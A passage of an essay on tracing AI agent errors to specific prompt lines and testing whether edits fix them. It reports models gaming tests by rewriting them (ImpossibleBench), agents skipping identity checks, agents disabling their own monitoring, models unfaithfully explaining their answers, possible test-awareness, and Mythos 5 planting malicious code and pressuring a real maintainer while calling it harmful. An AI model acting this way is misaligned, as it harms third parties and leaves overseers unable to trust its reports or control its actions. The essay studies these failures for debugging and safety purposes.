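If the shop doesn't suspect a particular line, testing each of 20 lines takes 4,200 runs (200 for the full prompt and 200 for each deletion). At the usual significance threshold, about one line that has no effect will seem to have one. The shop could instead delete half of the lines, see whether the errors stop, and keep halving the group that contains the cause. This takes about five rounds and 1,200 runs, but it works only if a single line is responsible and the agent still behaves sensibly with half its instructions missing. For example, if the deleted half contains the refund limit, the errors will stop because the agent no longer has a limit to exceed, whether or not that half contains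 the cause.

### Replacing the line with a paraphrase

Deleting a line removes both its meaning and its wording, so a successful ablation doesn't show which of them caused the error. The decisive control is to replace the line with a paraphrase, such as "Regular customers deserve generous treatment". If the error stops, the wording caused it.

| Version of the prompt | Failure rate if the meaning is the cause | Failure rate if the wording is the cause |
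|---|---|---|
| Line as written | 20% | 20% |
| Line deleted | 10% | 10% |
| Line paraphrased | about 20% | about 10% |

The literalist's view depends on most errors falling in the middle column, where the meaning of a line caused the error. A reader can then at least see afterwards why the agent erred, and the shop can fix the line by changing what it tells the agent to do. If the wording caused the error instead, finding the line teaches the shop nothing that would help it interpret the next one.

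The shop should spread its 200 runs over about 20 paraphrases, since any one may have quirks, and check that each keeps the original meaning. "Treat regular customers warmly" might stop the unapproved refunds, but "generous" in the original line can refer to money or manner, while "warmly" refers only to manner. That result would reveal an ambiguity that a careful reader could have noticed in the original line.

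Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves every later line, and models sometimes respond to such trivial changes. To check for this, the shop can replace the loyalty line with an irrelevant line of similar length, such as its opening hours. If the failure rate is still 20 percent, the content of the loyalty line wasn't the cause, and deleting it helped for some incidental reason.

### When two lines cause the same error

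Ablation misleads when either of two lines is enough to cause the error, as when the $50 limit and a rule about discount codes would each send the discounted $60 order to a supervisor. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical clone, removing one agent reveals nothing about its contribution because its clone still does the same work.

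The standard remedy is the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. Imagine building the prompt from nothing by adding its lines one at a time, and record how much the failure rate rises when each line goes in. A line's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(lines before i, plus line i) − v(lines before i)]

Here v is the failure rate of a prompt that contains only the lines in parentheses. The table compares two lines that can each cause the error alone with two that cause it only together.

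| | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with neither line | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate with one line | 100% | 0% |
| Failure rate with both lines | 100% | 100% |
| Fall when one line is removed from the full prompt | 0 points | 100 points |
| Shapley value of each line | 50 points | 50 points |

In the middle column, whichever line is added first accounts for the whole effect, and each line is added first half of the time. Each line therefore has a Shapley value of 50 points, which identifies two causes that ablation missed. The Shapley values are also 50 points in the last column, but the repair is different. The shop has to delete both lines if either is enough to cause the error, and only one if both are needed. A developer who looked only at Shapley values couldn't tell these cases apart, so it makes sense to calculate the ordinary ablation effect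 as well.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. Twenty lines have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and running each one 200 times would take about 210 million runs. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to shuffle the pieces of text at random, add them one by one, and average the change each piece makes over several shuffles. Fifty shuffles of 20 lines, with one run at every step, take about 1,000 runs. Each line's estimate would then have a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 50 points but not one of 10. Running each combination several times gives steadier estimates, as *llmSHAP* (2025) notes, but this becomes difficult with reasoning models, which use a lot of computation on every run.

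Many of those combinations are also prompts that nobody would use, such as one with a rule about discount codes but no refund policy. For a short prompt, it may be simpler to read the instructions, pick out the lines that affect the same decision, and delete them together. Even testing every pair among 20 lines would give the shop only 190 pairs to try.

### Faster attribution methods

Context attribution is the problem of tracing a model's output to parts of its prompt, and most research on it concerns documents rather than instructions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that caused a model's statement from text that supports it. Tracing an error means finding the text that caused it. If a model misreads a sentence and says something false, that sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it.

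Their method removes random sets of sentences and calculates how likely the model would have been to give the same response without them. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log[f / (1 − f)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here f is the probability of the original response, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it wasn't, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. Because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure favors setting most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences. The program reads the probability of the response directly from the model, so it doesn't need hundreds of runs to estimate a failure rate. But the formula adds up separate effects, so it describes the model badly when sentences have an effect only in combination.

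Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove how few evaluations of a model can estimate the effect of removing each token. If the effects of complicated interactions shrink fast enough, estimating all of them to within an error ε takes a number of evaluations proportional to:

√log(1/ε) / ε

This formula doesn't depend on the prompt's length. For ε = 0.01 it gives about 215 evaluations, before a constant factor, while removing tokens one at a time from a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000. However, each of the method's evaluations takes more computation than an ordinary one and requires access to the model's internal calculations. The test used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. A shop with a 20-line prompt would gain nothing from the method, since deleting each line in turn takes only 20 evaluations. The method also estimates the effect of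 removing one piece at a time, so it misses duplicated causes, as ordinary ablation does.

Other methods avoid most of the removals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a small predictor once on the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model's calculation draws on each token. Each new attribution then takes little compute. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) is closest to the shop's problem because it traces the model's internal activity to individual paragraphs of a system prompt. Its test used a contrived prompt of 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each designed to depend on one paragraph. Real errors are probably harder to trace, because several lines may affect the same decision.

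A developer could apply these methods to a single step of an agent's run by measuring how each line affects the probability that the model calls the refund tool. This takes much less compute than replaying the whole conversation, but it holds everything before that step fixed. Suppose the loyalty line had led the agent to promise a refund three messages earlier. When the agent calls the tool, the promise is already in the prompt, so deleting the loyalty line may change almost nothing. The developer would correctly trace the refund to the promise but miss the instruction that led to it.

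### Checking the record against the rules

When an agent has ignored an instruction, finding the error takes a different kind of search, because the line it broke did not cause the error. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that looks for broken rules. A language model lists the rules stated explicitly in the agent's prompt and writes a plan of the steps that the customer's request should involve. Other calls to the model then compare the record of a run with the rules and the plan.

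The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 records of simulated customer service in telecom, retail and air travel, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. For the airline agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent could say and 36 about the order of its actions. In one run, a customer asked Claude to cancel duplicate bookings. Claude canceled the right flights and got a perfect score from the benchmark, which checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. But Claude had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the airline's instructions forbid, and had said it thought the new itinerary made more sense.

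Claude violated procedure at least once in 48 (83 percent) of the 58 runs in which it got a perfect score. Most of the violations were probably harmless. Of the 723 violations in Claude's records, 449 involved combining a message with a tool call, and some of the others were departures from the plan AgentPex had written, such as not checking the bookings again after canceling them. More seriously, in seven instances o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity.

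These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that a correct result can hide a broken rule. This matters for the argument that a literal agent's errors must come from its instructions, because that argument holds only if the agent follows instructions competently. A shop can now test that cheaply. Checking one record cost about 2 cents, so checking ten thousand of similar length would cost about $190.

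If the result is bad and the agent broke no rule, the fault is more likely to be in the instructions, as with the discounted $60 order. But AgentPex has to interpret the refund line too. A judge that compares the limit with the payment would report a violation, while one that compares it with the order total would not.

The evidence that AgentPex identifies violations correctly is thin. People checked 13 of the violations it reported and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small is still compatible with about one false alarm in five. Sharma and colleagues also say that it only detects violations and doesn't find their causes or repair them. A developer who learns that the agent skipped a rule therefore still has to run ablations to find out whether another line interfered.

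### Asking the model

The easiest way to trace an error would be to ask the agent which instruction led to it. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested whether models can answer questions like this. In one task, they divided a prompt into three parts, removed each part in turn, and ran every version five times. They then asked the model which part, if removed, would most change its answer.

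Claude Opus 4.7 got one of these wrong. The prompt was a question about how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle, followed by an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model did not follow that instruction and answered 1 in all five runs. Removing the instruction did not change the answer, but removing the request for hours changed it in every run, usually to 60, the time in minutes. When asked to explain the error, the model attributed it to the instruction it had not followed.

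A person reading the prompt might well have made the same guess, since an order to give a wrong answer looks important. Other results suggest that models partly guess from the text. A model with special access to the causes of its behavior should explain itself better than another model could, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage. In some tests, a Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behavior better than the Llama model did. An explanation guessed from the text has the same weakness as a prediction made from the instructions.

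Across nine kinds of question and 18 models, the best average score was just 0.147 above that of a predictor that used only the frequency of each outcome, and well short of perfect. Further training helped three open models. Zeng and colleagues also tried using models' self-reports to improve prompts, and found that the reports could suggest useful hypotheses but the effects were small.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report when supplied information influenced their answers. They asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the model to end by naming any supplied information that its answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was supplied, but at most once in the four runs without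 it.

Nine of 11 leading models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two were more forthcoming but less discriminating:

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it mattered | Credited it when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini's statement is nearly worthless as evidence because it is much the same whether or not the suggestion affected the model. GPT-5.5's statement is somewhat better evidence. If half of the suggestions had been influential, about 70 percent of the suggestions it identified as causes would have been real causes (55 / 78), but it would have missed almost half of the real ones.

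Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might reveal more about what influenced them than the answer does. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) showed that models also leave influential cues out of their reasoning, while Young (2026) found that reasoning models mention misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on influential and irrelevant suggestions, was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50, or chance, in the final answer. A developer who can read the reasoning may therefore learn more than a customer who sees only the answer.

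Training the final statement directly worked better. The researchers used the reruns to work out what the model should have said, then trained it on the corrected statements. This raised the Qwen model's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. But when the information came from a note in the system prompt, accuracy rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. The training hadn't included such notes, so adding them might help. The notes also supplied answers to questions rather than rules of conduct, and a model might report the influence of a rule better or worse. For now, a model's explanation is a reasonable way to choose which line to delete first, but it is a poor substitute for deleting the line and checking whether the error goes away.

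### Incidents at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have traced some public failures to specific lines. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted offensive messages, some with Nazi references. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Grok team wrote that it had used "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible, and named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two instructed it to reflect the tone of a post in its reply, and to reply like a human and be engaging. The team concluded that these lines had made Grok prioritize engaging the user over its values and repeat the hatred in the threads it was answering.

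A careful reader of the instruction to match a post's tone could have predicted that Grok would answer a hateful post with a hateful reply, though perhaps not how extreme the reply would be. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is consistent with Grok having erred by following instructions rather than ignoring them.

But the reader would have needed the right text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the problem began with an update to other code on July 7, and that the team later removed outdated code. This suggests that people checking the instructions they thought were in use could have missed the lines that mattered. Reporters had pointed to different lines. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, reported that xAI had recently changed Grok's public instructions to say it should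 "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line also seems likely to cause such behavior, so a reader could have predicted roughly the right kind of error and still blamed the wrong instruction. The Grok team's quoted statement gives no failure rates and mentions no test with paraphrases, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed, or whether rewording the same instructions would have made them safer.

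Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a case in which the problem was much harder to foresee from the text. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was getting worse. Anthropic found three causes, one of which was an instruction added to the system prompt on April 16 to shorten replies. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

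Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline in quality. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the instruction lowered performance by 3 percent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20. Someone reading the line could have guessed that the agent would explain itself less, but had little reason to expect worse code, and the people who wrote it evidently didn't expect that either.

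Small effects like this take many runs to trace. If the 3 percent means a fall from 70 to 67 percent of tasks completed, an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 3,750 independent runs of each version, though comparing the versions on the same tasks could reduce that number. Anthropic also says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the effect may have depended on lines that a simple ablation leaves in place. The company doesn't report testing a paraphrase, which could help distinguish two explanations. The limits of 25 and 100 words may have been too strict, in which case any clear wording would have done the same harm, or this particular wording may have made the model terse in its work as well as in its messages.

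The other two causes were outside the instructions. Anthropic had lowered the default setting for how much computation the model uses on a task, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Complaints had begun by early March, more than a month before the length limits existed. A team that assumed the fault was in the prompt could have deleted each line in turn without finding the cause of those early complaints.

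ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for why its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Hardly anyone could have foreseen this error from the text of the instructions.

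## Whether correcting the text corrects the agent

Finding the line that caused an error is useful only if editing that line changes what the agent does. OpenAI told developers that one firm sentence would almost always be enough, but that claim is only about stopping the error. The shop also needs the edit to leave the handling of other orders unchanged and to keep working when the model company releases a new version.

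### Whether the edit takes effect

The best evidence that wording can stop an error comes from programming. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks that come with tests and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. A program that follows the description can't pass these tests, so any model that passes has cheated, for example by rewriting a test or by making the program recognize the test and return the answer needed to pass.

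Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on 103 short problems. All four told the model to follow the description and, in capitals, not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to get a pass. Stricter wording cut the cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent for GPT-5, and from more than 85 percent to 33 percent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. A reader could have predicted the direction of both changes. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable problems.

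The experiment also shows how easy it is to edit the wrong line. Both models still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under a prompt that left out the order to pass all the tests. That order seems the obvious cause of cheating in the loosest prompt because it conflicts with the description. The software kept reporting failed tests and allowed up to ten attempts, so the rest of the prompt may still have pushed the models toward passing.

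Strict wording reduced cheating much less on 349 tasks from real software projects, where the models worked as agents with tools. GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time with the strict prompt and 66 percent with a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 and 55 percent of the time, a difference that chance could explain. On these tasks, Claude models cheated mostly by modifying the tests, which the prompt had already forbidden, so repeating a rule that an agent is ignoring may not help much.

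Another edit worked better for the OpenAI models. Zhong and colleagues told the models that if they found an error in the task, they could ask for human help by submitting a phrase that ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Opus 4.1 improved much less. The shop might likewise gain more by telling its agent when to forward an order than by adding another warning about refunds.

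These corrections ran to several sentences, but many useful edits change a single word. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested such edits on 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. In one part of the study, a language model swapped one key word at a time, such as "max" for "min", in up to ten steps. Six models wrote programs for the edited problems, and the researchers ran the programs on the original tests. A program that correctly solved the edited problem should usually fail those tests, but 46 percent of the programs passed, meaning they still solved the original problem.

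The 54 percent probably overstates how often the swap made a difference, because the models failed 8 to 15 percent of the problems before any edit. After adjusting for those failures, the new word changed the result in about half of the cases the models would otherwise have passed. A program that failed the old tests also didn't necessarily solve the new problem. However, Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may have remained compatible with the old tests, in which case passing them was not a mistake.

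In another part of the study, the researchers tested three of the models by deleting text instead. They report that the models still passed in 85 percent of cases after 90 percent of the prompt was deleted. (By their description, they deleted a tenth of the remaining text at each step, which would leave 35 percent after ten steps.) The models evidently recognized well-known problems from what was left, especially the name of the function they had to write. When the researchers replaced that name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65 percent. Hiding the name also made the models more responsive to swapped words, and 66 percent of the programs then failed the old tests.

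This matters to the shop if it changes "under $50" to "over $50" but leaves the agent's refund tool named "refund_small_order", because the tool's name is also part of the prompt and still supports the old rule. Anyone who edits a line should look for other text that still describes the previous behavior. The shop has one advantage in that its refund policy isn't a famous puzzle with a stock answer the model may have seen many times.

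### Facts and prohibitions

An author can also try to correct an agent by telling it something about its situation and letting it draw the conclusion. This failed badly in a replay of a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise when the model tried to plant malicious code in an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

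In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment before the attack, using simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. Because the exercise was long, software had replaced the earlier part of the prompt with a summary. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, at least as often as without them.

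They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. This partly supports the literalists, because the agent obeyed an explicit prohibition far more often than it acted on the facts behind it. But 3 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 31 percent, and any rate in that range is much too high for an attack on a stranger.

The edit could have been cleaner, because the summary still listed steps of the attack among the agent's plans, which the new section contradicted. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits like this would often appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where they might have had more effect.

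Asking the agent about the correction would have been misleading. After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked when they said it would do harm, though for three of them this mismatch mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The shop should therefore check an edit by replaying orders, because an agent that can explain the new refund rule may still not apply it.

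### Finding the right edit

Some errors require changing something other than the instructions. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes agents that asked a reasonable question, received the answer, and then asked again, in 45 to 67 percent of episodes across three models. A developer might add the instruction "Never ask the same question twice". But the software had not included the agent's question in the next prompt, so the agent couldn't see that it had already asked. Once the software included the question, the error disappeared in both models tested. The instruction would have left that fault in place and might have stopped the agent from asking again when it had good reason to, such as after an unclear answer.

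Even when an instruction would help, somebody has to think of it. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, gave two small models short rules for playing text-based games. Rules written by people raised the models' success rate from 15.6 to 20.6 percent. People also matched each game with the right rule, so this tested whether the models could use good advice. Rules that the models wrote from records of their own attempts did not reliably beat the original instructions. Ray and Goyal examined 32 of these rules and found that 16 were shortcuts, wrong or malformed, and nine were plausible but too general. Larger models may well write better rules, but the result shows that an agent can be hard to correct from the record of its failures alone, even if it is easy to correct for someone who knows the answer.

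### What else the edit changes

An edit that fixes a rare error can do more harm than good if it makes the agent slightly worse at everything else. Let s be the share of cases where the error occurs, g the fall in the failure rate for those cases, and h the rise in the failure rate for all the others. The overall failure rate then changes by:

(1 − s)h − sg

Suppose 2 percent of the shop's orders have a discount, the agent mishandles all of them, and an edit fixes them all. The edit still causes more failures overall if it raises the failure rate on other orders by more than about 2 percentage points. If that rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, the shop would need about 1,140 independent runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. The length limit in Claude Code did roughly this much damage, and Anthropic missed it in its first weeks of testing.

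*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) found the same trade-off in revisions to an agent's playbook, the written guidance it works from. When the editor saw a failed question and its answer, the revisions fixed that question but broke more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. Most of the damage came from revisions that rewrote the line on response length and format. That line applies to every answer, so changing it to fix one risks breaking others.

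The results were better when the researchers had planted rules in the playbook that caused many failures. The revisions then also fixed other failures of the same kind and raised the overall score. Literalists hope for this situation, in which many errors come from one bad line. In an ordinary playbook, the failures apparently had no such common cause.

Smaller edits did not reliably cause fewer new errors. Restricting revisions to one module of the system slightly reduced the number of correct answers that became wrong for a Qwen model, but increased it for a Phi model and for an agent that used tools.

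Edits can also affect each other. *DAAF* (2026) examined changes to parts of an agent system that many requests share, such as instructions, routing rules and stored knowledge. Only 11 percent of the changes had a measurable effect when made alone, compared with 31 percent when combined with others. A team that releases several fixes together should therefore test them together as well as separately.

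The most common way to correct a prompt is to add a line, but prompts that grow this way become harder for models to follow. Yang and colleagues tested how often models met requirements in tasks such as giving travel advice. When the prompt contained one requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7 percent of the time. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 requirements in only about 5 percent of its responses (0.85¹⁹), compared with 78 percent if it met each one 98.7 percent of the time.

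Some of these requirements conflicted, such as a request to make product descriptions easy to skim, which clashed with other rules about format. But compliance also fell for many requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples, for instance, dropped by 81 percent. Stating everything the author cares about therefore doesn't reliably fix an underspecified prompt, at least with models from 2024.

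Deleting requirements from a prompt can improve performance. Yang and colleagues collected requirements from existing prompts and found that models reliably met 65 percent of them even when the prompt left them out. A program that searched for the best set of requirements to state raised average performance by 3.8 percent and made the prompts more than 40 percent shorter. The program had to keep checking every requirement, including those it had removed from the prompt.

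### Whether the fix lasts

Stating a requirement makes it more durable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it roughly halved the risk of a large drop after a model update. When the prompt didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write it than the May version it replaced. A developer relying on the earlier behavior would have had no warning of the change.

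A correction also has to keep working when other parts of the prompt are edited later. Here the difference between stated and unstated requirements was larger. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that stated different sets of requirements and measured how much each requirement's success rate varied across them. After they controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7.9 points for unstated ones. If the shop wants disputed refunds to go to a supervisor, it should write that in the prompt even if the agent already forwards them.

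The same written rule can produce different results in different models. Under the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated 1 percent of the time and o3 cheated 33 percent. A developer who tuned the wording on one model and then switched to the other would have had to tune it again.

Updates can also fix an error that edits couldn't. Järviniemi and colleagues ran several models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. It is unclear how much of this drop is real improvement, because newer Anthropic models may have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often.

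If an update removes the original error, the correction may become a burden, as Anthropic warns about instructions written for older models. After each update, the shop could delete its old corrections one at a time, replay the orders that prompted them, and keep only those that still change the outcome.

### Literal and inferring agents

The literalist can claim that these results favor an agent that sticks to the text. Stated requirements held up better than the model's guesses, both when the model changed and when the rest of the prompt changed. An author who wants a behavior to last should therefore state it, and should want an agent that doesn't add its own guesses.

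A correction can also fail because the model guesses at what the author intended. The models that solved LeetCode problems from fragments were, in effect, inferring what the author wanted. This helps when text is missing, but it may also explain why they often solved the familiar version of a problem that someone had deliberately changed. Mythos 5 made a worse guess about intent, and the 16 added facts did not stop it from attacking. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it argued in about a third of its answers that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have provided this way in.

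Defenders of inferred intent can reply that the models in these cases inferred intent badly. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its target was a real person, and no sensible reading of the designers' wishes included attacking one. Following the instructions literally might not have helped. The maintainer wasn't on the exercise's list of forbidden targets, which a literal agent could have taken as permission to attack. An agent that understood why the list existed would have left strangers alone.

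They can also point to what a literal agent would miss. Models reliably met about two in five of the requirements that Yang and colleagues left unstated. A strictly literal agent has no reason to meet a requirement that its instructions neither state nor imply. Its failure to warn a traveler about the weather would be easy to predict and would persist through every update, but the traveler would still not get the warning. The prompt's author could add the missing requirements, but the trial with 19 of them shows that doing so can have drawbacks.

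I think the main difficulty for both sides is that *What Prompts Don't Say* compares stated and unstated requirements in the same models, rather than comparing agents that follow instructions literally with agents that infer what was left unstated.

The line about weather warnings might steady an agent that infers intent as much as it would steady a literal agent. The results are therefore a good reason to write down important requirements, but they only weakly support choosing an agent that refuses to guess about the rest. An update can also change how a literal agent fills gaps.

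*ImpossibleBench*, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* and the AISI replay don't compare the two dispositions directly either. A direct test could run one model with each of Anthropic's two system prompt passages, one encouraging guesses about intent and the other discouraging them, and give it the same shop rules, orders and corrections both times. Researchers would count how often each correction stopped the error and how many other orders it affected, then repeat the test on the next version of the model. They would also need to score the results against what the shop's owner wanted, because an agent could be perfectly steady without being useful, for example by forwarding every order to a supervisor.
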